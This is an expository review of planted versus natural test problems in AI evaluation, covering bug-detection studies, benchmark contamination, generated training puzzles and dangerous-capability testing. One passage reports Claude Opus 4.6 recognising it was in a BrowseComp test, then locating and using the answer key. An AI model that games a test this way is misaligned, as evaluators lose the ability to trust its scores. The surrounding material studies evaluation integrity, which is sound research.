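The researchers looked for this information with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. Before the model wrote its first step, probes could predict whether the model would need a given quantity, with 99.6 percent accuracy on 21-operation problems and 95.5 percent on 32-operation problems. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the probes were not just solving the problems themselves. The model had also computed which quantities depended on which before it reached the question, including many quantities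 that turned out to be irrelevant.

The model's mistakes fit the same explanation. Ye, Xu and colleagues replaced the question in some problems with one about a different quantity, which changed the usual relationship between problem and question. On the longest problems, the model included about one unnecessary quantity for every two solutions. The probe for necessary quantities was right 92.0 percent of the time overall on these problems, but only 23.6 percent of the time for the unnecessary quantities that the model calculated. In most of those cases, the model's internal state represented the quantity as necessary before the model wrote anything.

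This makes it likely that the model uses the information the probes detect, but the evidence is indirect. Unlike the researchers who found a search algorithm in small transformers, these researchers did not change the internal states to see whether the solutions changed too. Apart from the replaced questions, the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the experiment can't show how well the skill would carry over to problems from another source.

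## Comparisons of planted problems with natural ones

People usually want a score on planted problems to predict how a model will do on natural ones. Testing this requires measuring performance on both. Most studies that do so use faulty code, because researchers can insert bugs into working programs and also collect bugs that arose by accident.

### Natural and inserted bugs in the same designs

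The closest comparison is in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested 12 language models on reviewing modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A model saw a specification and one module, and had to judge, without running the module, whether it was correct. For each of 42 designs, the study had a correct module, one with a natural bug and one with an inserted bug. The natural bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write the module. The inserted bugs were mutations, single automatic edits such as swapping an operator or flipping a comparison.

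Twelve models each judged 42 designs with each kind of bug, giving 504 verdicts per kind. The models missed 28 natural bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 mutations (1.8 percent), and ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than mutations. They wrongly rejected correct modules at similar rates in the two conditions (22 and 21 percent), as expected, since these modules were the same in both. Differences between the designs can't explain the gap in missed bugs. Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible token in otherwise good code, whereas a natural bug of this kind is part of code that a model generated to look right.

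The ratio of about three to one is imprecise. It could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.5 even if all the verdicts were independent, and they aren't, because all the models judged the same designs. A pooled figure can also depend heavily on one weak model. In Mahmud's larger set of 114 designs, Llama 3.3 70B missed 30 bugs and the other eleven models together missed 29. The natural bugs also came from older code-writing models, so the result may not hold for human engineers' mistakes.

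Natural bugs also need checking. Mahmud's original set had 120 designs, but in six of them the "buggy" module worked properly and failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the bugs counted as missed. Without this check, natural bugs would have looked much harder to catch than they are.

### Artificial flaws that were harder to repair

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested 14 models, all now old, on repairing security flaws in Java programs. Fifteen of the flaws were real, and 41 were artificial variants. Another language model had made the variants by altering the fixed version of the code so that the original flaw returned. A repair counted as successful if the program passed tests that trigger the flaw. Eight of the 15 real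 flaws were repaired by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 variants. Each of the 14 models had a higher success rate on the real flaws.

These totals exaggerate the difference. Three of the flaws account for 23 of the 41 variants, and no model repaired any of the three in either form. One of them required an update to a software library outside the code that the models saw. Without these three, at least one model repaired 8 of 12 real flaws and 10 of 18 variants. The average model still repaired 42 percent of the real flaws but only 17 percent of the variants.

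One of the study's examples suggests why models might find the artificial flaws harder than the real ones. In the real flaw, a program builds a web address without checking it for "..", which lets an attacker reach restricted directories. The official repair checks the finished address. The artificial variant keeps this check but applies it to the wrong variable, so a solver has to notice that a check that looks sensible does nothing. Another possible reason is that the models had seen the real flaws and their published repairs during training. The study can't separate these explanations.

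Mahmud's mutations and these variants are both small edits to correct code, yet one kind was easier than natural bugs and the other was harder. The models reviewing hardware could compare each module with a specification, whereas the models repairing Java got a single function and were told it contained a vulnerability.

Other comparisons also disagree. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of automated code review, the F1 score, which reflects both missed bugs and false alarms, fell from 84.7 to 6.6 when only real samples were counted. The paper attributes the drop to inserted bugs being short, familiar and unambiguous. By contrast, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) creates bugs by learning to reverse real bug fixes, and models solved these less often than the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Both results are weaker evidence than Mahmud's, because the real and synthetic samples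 may differ in much more than their origin.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports no evidence that programmers with more than five years of Python experience could reliably tell its inserted bugs from natural ones. This doesn't show that the two kinds are equally hard to fix, because a bug can look natural and still be easier or harder to fix than most.

### The Juliet test suite

Juliet is a collection of tens of thousands of small programs with deliberate security flaws, along with versions without them. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*, Khare, Dutta and colleagues (2023) compared Juliet with OWASP, which is also synthetic, and with CVEFixes, which contains real flaws from open-source projects. They tested 16 models, also now old, on 1,000 pieces of code from each of five data sets. Half of each sample was vulnerable,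 so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Data set | Origin | Best accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet, Java | Synthetic | 76% | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Juliet, C/C++ | Synthetic | 65% | Qwen 2.5 14B |
| OWASP, Java | Synthetic | 60% | CodeLlama 13B |
| CVEFixes, Java | Real | 57% | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| CVEFixes, C/C++ | Real | 56% | Qwen 2.5 32B |

The best scores average 67 percent on the synthetic sets and 56.5 percent on the real ones, a difference of 10.5 points. But the synthetic sets differ from each other by more than that, and OWASP was only 3 points easier than the real Java code. For SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, the real Java code was easier. Seven models scored above 60 percent on it, and none did on the synthetic Java code.

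Part of the gap probably comes from missing information. The models received only single functions, and real flaws in C and C++ often depend on data structures defined elsewhere in the program, whereas Juliet's examples contain everything the solver needs. Giving models the whole project would make the comparison fairer.

Juliet also contains generator artifacts. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that Juliet's file names include the type of flaw, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection". *Beyond True or False* (2026) had to remove comments that marked the flaw, and function names and printed messages that revealed the label. Khare and colleagues had also removed the obvious hints, so these can't account for the 10.5 points.

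Results can fail to carry over even from one collection of real flaws to another. LineVul, a specialized detector, had an F1 of 92 on BigVul, the collection of real flaws it was developed on. When Khare and colleagues tested it on CVEFixes, another collection of real flaws, its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as when they trained it on Juliet instead.

How a detector uses planted examples can matter as much as the examples themselves. In *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery*, Arasteh and Hauser (2025) trained two detectors on planted examples from Juliet and tested them on 24 real vulnerable programs from Debian, a version of Linux. The detector that analyzed whole functions found 2 of the flaws, while the one that analyzed only the code relevant to a possible flaw found 17. Juliet's functions are much smaller than those in real software, and the second detector was less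 affected by that difference.

### Planted flaws with a public original

When someone plants a flaw in public software, a clean copy is available for comparison. In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models can use that copy. They run HackTheSilicon, a competition whose organizers insert flaws into open-source chip designs, and they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 such flaws. In one condition, the model received only a list of the differences between the altered design and the original. In another, it received the altered code and material from a search system that could retrieve the original code and descriptions of known weaknesses.

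The researchers then had a language model rewrite parts of the design by renaming signals, restructuring logic and adding harmless differences. A separate program verified that the result was functionally equivalent to the original.

| Condition | Flaws found, before and after rewriting | Reports that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3%, 54.3% | 67.2%, 15.5% |
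| Code and search system | 77.1%, 48.9% | 69.2%, 15.3% |

If each correct report named a different flaw, the first row implies that the number of reports rose from about 62 to about 175. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing texts rather than reasoning about security.

That conclusion goes too far, especially for the first condition. The model there had only a list of differences, and the rewriting added many harmless ones. A human expert with the same list would also have had much more to rule out. In both conditions, the models still found about half of the flaws. A cleaner test would leave the flawed design unchanged and remove access to the original. This would measure how much the original helps without also making the code less familiar or the list longer. Still, the fall in the share of correct reports is a good reason to suspect that public originals inflate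 scores on inserted flaws. An auditor looking for an unknown natural bug usually has no correct version for comparison.

### Training on generated puzzles

Researchers can also train a model on generated problems and test whether it improves on ordinary ones. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced a library of more than 100 puzzle generators. They used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems.

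On GSM8K, both models improved by 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. On MATH, Llama's score rose from 45.1 to 46.2 percent and Qwen's from 48.5 to 58.2 percent. Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance variation. Some of that gain may come from learning to format answers, which the training rewarded. The MATH test included no worked examples showing the format, while the GSM8K test included eight.

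Gains on other generated problems could be much larger. After training on algorithmic puzzles, Qwen's score on the library's algebra tasks rose from 23.8 to 52.9 percent. Improvement across a library of generated tasks therefore poorly predicts how much a model will improve outside it.

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) compared four collections of generated problems under the same conditions. They continued training SmolLM3, another 3-billion-parameter model, on ordinary text and instructions, and replaced a fifth of this material with generated problems. The tests were DROP, which asks questions about passages; LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning; ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions; and the algorithmic part of BIG-Bench Hard.

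| Generated problems added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

Only Reasoning Core, the researchers' own collection, improved all four scores, and its gains were small except on DROP. The other three collections lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison somewhat favors Reasoning Core because it was designed for this kind of training, while Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were mainly meant for reinforcement learning. The ranking of the four collections also changed with the model and the length of training.

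Neither study reports a separate coding test, so they don't show how much generated puzzles help with ordinary programming. The olympiad gains in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* are further evidence that puzzle training can help with mathematics, at least for some models and on some measures.

Sileo and colleagues also found that training a model on a correct planted path can work less well than training it on the answer alone. On tasks such as finding a route through a graph, models trained on every step of a standard algorithm did worse on the development tests than models trained only on final answers, even with the same training budget. Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments with star-shaped graphs had already shown one way training on correct steps can produce a poor model.

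Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks they audited and in nine SynLogic generators. One scoring program gave full credit for any answer that wasn't blank, and one generator could print constraints that contradicted its stored solution. Planting guarantees a correct answer only if the printed problem, the stored answer and the scoring program all agree. When they don't, scores on planted and natural problems can differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

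### Rankings and absolute scores

Results on planted problems can predict performance on natural ones in two ways. Absolute scores transfer if a model that gets 80 percent on the planted problems also gets about 80 percent on natural ones. Rankings transfer if the model that does better on planted problems also does better on natural ones, even if the scores differ. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs the ranking, but someone deciding whether a model can review code unsupervised needs the absolute score to estimate how many bugs it will miss.

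In Mahmud's comparison, the absolute rate of missed bugs did not transfer from planted bugs to natural ones. A ranking by overall accuracy probably would, because the models differed mostly in how often they rejected correct modules. That rate ranged from 2 to 59 percent on the larger set, and the kind of bug has no effect on it. But the planted bugs are nearly useless for ranking models by their ability to catch bugs, since twelve models missed only nine in total.

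For the Java repairs, the 14 models' scores on real flaws and on artificial variants have a rank correlation of about 0.44. The two best models on the variants were also among the best four on the real flaws. The order of the other models changed considerably. One version of Mistral 7B tied for second place on the real flaws but repaired only two variants. No model repaired more than eight of either kind, so chance could explain much of the change in order.

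Khare and colleagues found a different best model on each of their five data sets, but even the best scores on the real code were so close to 50 percent that the ranking there may be mostly noise. The comparison is clearer for search agents, whose scores fell sharply from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp but whose order stayed largely the same.

A planted test that is too easy can't rank models. Outside code, this happened with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find a sentence planted in a long text. In *HELMET* (2024), Yen, Gao and colleagues compared such synthetic tasks with more realistic uses of long documents, such as summarizing them, and found that the synthetic tasks did not reliably predict performance on the realistic ones. Most models at the time had perfect needle scores but differed widely on harder tasks.

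Planted problems are sometimes easier than natural ones and sometimes harder, so no single adjustment can convert one score into the other. A tester who generalized from Mahmud's results would expect more failures on natural problems, and would be wrong about the Java repairs. Each type of planted problem needs its own calibration, in which the same models attempt planted and natural problems of the same kind, with the same instructions and access to information. The natural problems' labels also need checking, since six of Mahmud's pairs were faulty.

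Even a very high score on planted problems is hard to interpret without a calibration against natural ones. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) inserted one security flaw into each of a large set of ordinary C files, and Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4 percent of the flaws. They included no natural flaws, so the result doesn't indicate how many the model would find in a real audit.

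Calibrating a good model takes many problems because such a model makes few mistakes. At the average rates in Mahmud's comparison, one model reviewing 42 designs would miss about two natural bugs and one mutation. With separate samples of natural bugs and mutations, a tester would need roughly 380 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in a single model. Pooling results from several models reduces the number of bugs needed, but the pooled result may not hold for the model someone wants to use.

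## Contamination when every test item is new

A generator can write problems that almost certainly match nothing in a model's training data, but matching text is only one way for exposure to raise a score. For the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a model could benefit from five kinds of exposure:

- The item itself: the model trained on this exact question and its answer.
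- A near copy in meaning: it trained on "Which politician took over from Namibia's founding leader?", which shares few words with the original but has the same answer.
- The generator's patterns: it trained on many other questions from the same source and learned, say, where in the paragraphs the answer usually appears.
- The underlying facts: it already knows that Hifikepunye Pohamba was Namibia's second president.
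- The answer key: it can use the web during the test and finds a page that lists the answers.

Writing a new question ensures that a model hasn't seen that exact question before. It doesn't protect against earlier exposure to the generator's patterns or the underlying facts, and it only partly protects against exposure to near copies and answer keys.

### Copies of the item

Many generated tests lose even the basic protection against contamination, because their builders publish one fixed set of problems that everyone reuses. One example is ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 generated logic-grid puzzles. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in its reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers,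 who report ZebraLogic scores, have since fixed the mistake.

In an older experiment, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie et al., 2024) examined what models learn from such copies, using generated Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, yet her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "We are of different kinds", Bob is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that has memorized the original puzzle will tend to repeat the old answer.

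To measure memorization, Xie and colleagues multiplied a model's accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of its solved puzzles that it failed after a small change. A model that solves 90 percent of the originals and fails 40 percent of those after the change scores 0.36. After training, models solved nearly all the puzzles they had trained on but often failed the changed versions. The same training made them better at puzzles they had never seen, so proof that a model memorized some items doesn't rule out that it also learned to solve new ones.

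### Near copies in meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues call training on near copies "soft contamination". They count a training example as a near copy if it states the same task as the test item, states a broader task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. To find near copies, they converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data into vectors that represent meaning, picked the closest matches for each test item, and had a language model judge them. They found at least one near copy for 75.9 percent of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and for every short Python exercise in MBPP.

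The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition of a near copy is broad enough to cover much of a good programming education. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which anyone learning to program will do many times. The CodeForces result is more worrying because those problems are supposed to require some invention, although the easier ones were more likely to have a near copy.

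Standard filters miss almost all of these near copies because they look for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filters that several developers have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the near copies. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

To measure the effect on scores, they split each of three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact or near copies of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. MuSR consists of generated stories, such as murder mysteries, in which the clues follow a planted tree of reasoning. The last column gives the score on a related test before and after training on near copies.

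| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half, unseen half | Near copies: seen half, unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 87.5%, 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 39.2%, 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table shows the type of near copy that did best on the seen half. Near copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one type lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. That result is hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the test. Near copies of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, by nearly 12 points, so the model apparently learned something useful about programming from them.

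### The generator's patterns

The MuSR result matters most for generated tests. Accuracy rose by about 21 points both on the half of the test with copies in the training data and on the half without. The unseen stories were new to the model in the same sense as freshly generated items, but that did not keep training from raising the score. Training on passages that were only similar in topic changed the score by less than 3 points, so the gain came from practice on this particular kind of problem. The CLadder training runs described earlier had a similar effect on new CLadder questions.

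Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is weak. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent and guessing would score about 24 percent. A model that had become somewhat better at weighing clues might still have failed it. The researchers acknowledge this and advise testers to choose a related test on which the model scores well above chance.

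They also tried to imitate realistic amounts of contamination by including 500 near copies, four for each of 125 MuSR stories, in a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The effect was clearer in the two Qwen models, where it was already present after five passes.

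Calling this dose "realistic" is generous. The researchers based the rate of four copies per 10,000 examples on MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and they found no near copies of MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's training data that they searched. The experiment shows what would happen if generated mysteries became as common in training data as those exercises.

When a test's generator is simple, near copies and patterns are hard to separate. Replacing the kettle and the mayor in the earlier logic problem with a lantern and a baker produces an item that is new but still a near copy, because the proof is identical. A generator with few underlying structures will produce near copies, however many different texts it can generate.

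### Why contamination is hard to detect

When developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for doing this. They contaminated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on half the questions from six tests, along with solutions by a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points. They then measured how often each method gave a higher suspicion score to a question from the training half than to one from the other half. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time.

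At first, several methods that detect contamination by looking for unusually high confidence scored about 73 percent, and one that also assumes knowledge of the kind of data the model trained on scored 89 percent. The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on clean problems, a normal step in building a reasoning model. Detection weakened, and kept weakening with further training, but the benefit of contamination largely remained. After the clean reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 45.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for a model trained the same way without contamination.

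When contamination came after a model had already learned to reason, nearly every detection method did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues observed that such models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. This undermines the methods, which rely on a difference between seen and unseen questions. If exposure to some items helps equally with all the others, as it did on MuSR, there may be no difference to detect.

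In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a newer method to look for memorized answers. They require a model to give its final answer immediately, without reasoning first, both to the original question and to a version with a different story and different numbers. The model should do equally well on both if it can do the arithmetic silently, but better on the original if it has memorized the answer.

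The researchers tried this method on Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers confirm that it was trained on the MATH training questions. Without reasoning, the model got 49.3 percent of the original questions right and 31.3 percent of the changed versions. When the researchers reworded the originals but kept the numbers, it got 43.1 percent right, so the method can detect near copies as well as exact ones. On GSM1K, which came out after the model's training data ended, it got 23.3 percent of the originals and 22.2 percent of the changed versions right. With normal reasoning, the model did about equally well on original and changed questions, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

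Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. If chance would produce a gap that large only 1 percent of the time, the score is about 0.89. That is the highest probability of contamination the result could support if contamination was as likely as not to begin with, so it shouldn't be read as an 89 percent probability that contamination occurred.

The method works only for numerical problems so far, and with closed models the tester has to ask the model not to reason and trust that it complies. The method also probably can't detect exposure to a generator's patterns. A changed question has the same pattern as the original, so a model that had learned the pattern would do well on both and appear uncontaminated.

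### Planted questions as training material

Developers now generate planted questions for training. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that Alibaba trained mainly on synthetic questions. The program that generates them starts with an entity, searches the web for related ones, and links them into a dense network. It then selects a small part of the network, writes a question about it, and replaces names and dates with vague descriptions. People wrote the BrowseComp questions in much the same way.

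The agent scored 24.4 percent on BrowseComp after learning from worked examples and 35.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers report that training directly on the BrowseComp test questions worked substantially worse than training on their synthetic ones. They suggest that the synthetic questions are easier to learn from because they are more uniform, while the 1,266 human-written ones are few and varied. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, and a weak agent rarely solves a BrowseComp question. The researchers give no figures for this comparison, but it suggests that training on thousands of questions in a test's style can improve a model's score more than training on the test itself.

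Yandex, a Russian technology company, used such questions in pretraining, the earlier stage of training in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina et al., 2026) describes a program that starts from a web page, moves to a related entity on another page, and repeats this up to ten times. It then writes one question that a solver must answer by following the chain backward, and has a language model check for shortcuts. The company generated 10,000 questions and about a billion tokens of records of agents searching for the answers. Adding these records to pretraining raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus by about 3 points, or about 25 of its 830 questions, so chance could account for part of the gain.

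Neither case is clearly contamination, because practice on such questions can also build real search skills. During reinforcement learning, the Alibaba agent also improved by 6.7 to 12 points on three other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are very different from BrowseComp's. It probably became better at searching, although its training also included some mathematical and academic problems. But practice changes what a BrowseComp score means. When the test was new, a good score showed that an agent could handle a difficult, unfamiliar kind of search. Agents that have practiced on thousands of similar questions may do less well on searches that nobody has turned into a training set.

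### Facts that are too recent to know

LiveBrowseComp, discussed earlier, used recent facts to reduce what models could know in advance. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this defence. Three language-model agents search the web, reject unreliable or overly familiar information, and write questions whose final answers depend on facts from 2026. A program also checks each question's structure for shortcuts around the intended steps. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

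Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 46.2 percent of the English questions correctly with search and 9.0 percent closed-book. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3 percent with search and 14.0 percent closed-book. People solved 22 percent of a sample within two hours per question.

The closed-book scores are low but not zero, even for models that cannot have known the answers. DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in 2025, got 6.3 percent of the English questions and 10.3 percent of the Chinese ones right without searching. Only the final answer has to rest on a fact from 2026, and some of the supporting facts are older, so a model can sometimes narrow down the possibilities and guess. DeepSeek V3.2 may also have had an advantage because all three question-writing agents ran on it. Its larger successor, V4 Pro, scored only 0.8 percent in English and 3.5 percent in Chinese. If a model can more easily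 guess the answers to questions it wrote, testers should not evaluate it on those questions.

Scores on EvoBrowseComp are well below those on BrowseComp. GLM-5, for example, scored 39.2 percent on EvoBrowseComp's English questions and 62.0 percent on BrowseComp. Models may score lower because they can't rely on what they already know, but there are other possible reasons. The BrowseComp scores come from the models' developers, who may have used a different setup, and the EvoBrowseComp runs allowed at most 40 uses of the search tools. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded that limit on three-quarters of the English questions and scored 16.5 percent, compared with 34.5 percent at a lower setting. Some questions are also faulty. Human checkers found that 87.8 percent of a sample had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence.

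The protection is also temporary, because anyone can already download the questions and new models will train on the news of 2026 between updates. Wang and colleagues plan to replace questions once a year, since recent facts are scarce and generating questions is expensive. At each update they will remove any question that most leading models can answer closed-book.

### Finding the answer key during the test

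Limiting what a model learned beforehand doesn't help if it can look up the answers during the test. Anthropic reported such a case with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had tested on BrowseComp with one agent directing several others. The model's *System Card* (2026) first gave a score of 86.81 percent. A month later, an improved check for cheating flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems because the model had solved them in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and the corrected score was 86.57 percent.

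In two of the 11 flagged problems, the model suspected it was taking a test, identified the test, and found the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, it confirmed one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same thing on 16 more problems without success. In four cases, the model looked for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. The Decoder puts the rate of such cases at 0.87 percent, but that figure covers all 11 flagged problems. The two successful cases are about 0.16 percent of the test.

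The effect on the score was tiny, and even counting all 11 answers as wrong would have lowered it only to about 85.9 percent. The consequences for testing are larger. The first check missed these cases, so a tester who looked only at final answers would not have found them. The model had also begun to treat the question as a possible test because it was so specific that it seemed contrived. Planted questions often seem this way because their writers add clues until only one answer fits. In the terms used for logic formulas, the planting was not quiet, because it revealed that there was a test. Anthropic does not consider the behavior an alignment failure, since nobody had told the model to restrict its search, but it urges researchers to treat test integrity as an ongoing adversarial problem.

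### What each defence blocks

Testers have several defences, and each blocks different kinds of exposure.

| Defence | The item | Near copies | Generator's patterns | Underlying facts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from a public generator | Yes | Partly | No | No | If kept offline |
| Private generator | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No | If kept offline |
| Recent facts | Until published | Until published | No | For a time | If kept offline |
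| Invented world | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | If kept offline |
| Several independent generators | No | No | Exposes reliance on them | No | No |

A private generator prevents models from training on its output, but they may still learn the same patterns from similar public problems. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, is one case. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model trained on the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1. The reported scores come from a separate, semi-private set, so they can't reflect memorized answers, but they do reflect practice on puzzles of the same kind. Keeping a generator private also prevents outsiders from auditing it. Clarke and colleagues found CLadder's patterns by reading its public code.

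Tests set in invented worlds prevent models from relying on known facts more thoroughly than tests based on recent news do. PhantomWiki (2025), by Gong and colleagues, generates a population of fictional people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, writes an encyclopedia article about each, and computes the answers to questions that link them. A tester can create a new population for every evaluation, so no model can already know who a fictional person's cousin is, and no website lists the answers. But the kinds of relationship and the forms of the questions stay the same from one world to the next, and a model could train on thousands of these worlds. The articles are also far more uniform than the web, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model can search real sources.

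Testing a model on problems from several independent generators can reveal the effects of training on one generator's output, as it did for BERT on SimpleLogic, but it doesn't prevent that exposure. Comparing results across generators is most informative when at least one is private, because a developer can train on the output of every public generator.

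## Planted tasks in dangerous-capability evaluation

Before releasing a model, developers and government institutes test whether it could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many of these dangerous-capability evaluations use planted tasks. Most tests compare models with each other, but these evaluations have to establish whether a single model has a dangerous capability. The stakes are highest when the answer is no, because a developer that has ruled out a capability may release the model without protections against its misuse.

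### Ruling a capability in or out

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. The evaluator gives it one task that 90 percent of capable models and 5 percent of incapable ones would pass. Out of 100 models of each kind, 90 capable and 5 incapable ones pass, so a model that passes has a 95 percent chance of being capable. If a shortcut lets 40 of the incapable models pass, that chance falls to 90 in 130, or 69 percent.

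With the original task, 10 capable and 95 incapable models fail, so a model that fails has about a 10 percent chance of being capable. But peculiarities of a task, such as an unfamiliar tool, a tight time limit or a confusing instruction, can also make capable models fail. If only half of the capable models pass, a model that fails has a 34 percent chance of being capable.

| Task | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a failure |
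|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| With a shortcut | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| With peculiarities | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Shortcuts mostly make a pass less informative, and peculiarities mostly make a failure less informative. Misleading failures are worse for safety because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without needed protections, whereas a misleading pass may lead it to add unnecessary ones.

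The chance that a model is capable after it fails a task also depends on the starting odds. If the evaluator was already 90 percent sure that the model was capable, perhaps because its predecessor came close, that chance is 49 percent after a failure on the sound task and 83 percent after a failure on the peculiar one. More tasks help only if they have different weaknesses. Starting from even odds, failing five peculiar tasks lowers the chance to about 4 percent if their peculiarities are unrelated. If all five have the same confusing instruction, a model that fails one because of it will fail them all, and the chance stays at 34 percent.

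Tests used to rule out a capability can also stop being useful because models begin to pass them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model exceeded the limits on most tasks in one set of research problems, and Anthropic stopped using that set. On another set, the model scored 0.612. Anthropic would have ruled the capability out if the score had been below 0.6.

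Passing these tests did not show that the model could replace a researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on judgment, including a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher even after three months of work on its tools. Three thought it likely with such work, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reports no similar check on the other eleven, which made a negative result more likely. Anthropic warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

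### Capture-the-flag tasks

The usual planted test for cyberattack capability is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to exploit a flaw to recover a hidden string. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 such tasks from four competitions for human hackers. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Claude Opus 4.6, which solved an average of 93 percent in a single attempt, compared with 79 percent for Opus 4.5 and 60 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 solved all 37 when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

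Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, then solved every task on every attempt. *Section 3*, an online digest of that model's system card, also gives 100 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89 percent for Opus 4.5, well above their February scores. The later test used only 35 tasks, and other details of the setup may have changed, so differences of several points between reports may not reflect differences between models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber ability, all of which use real software, and Cybench is not among them.

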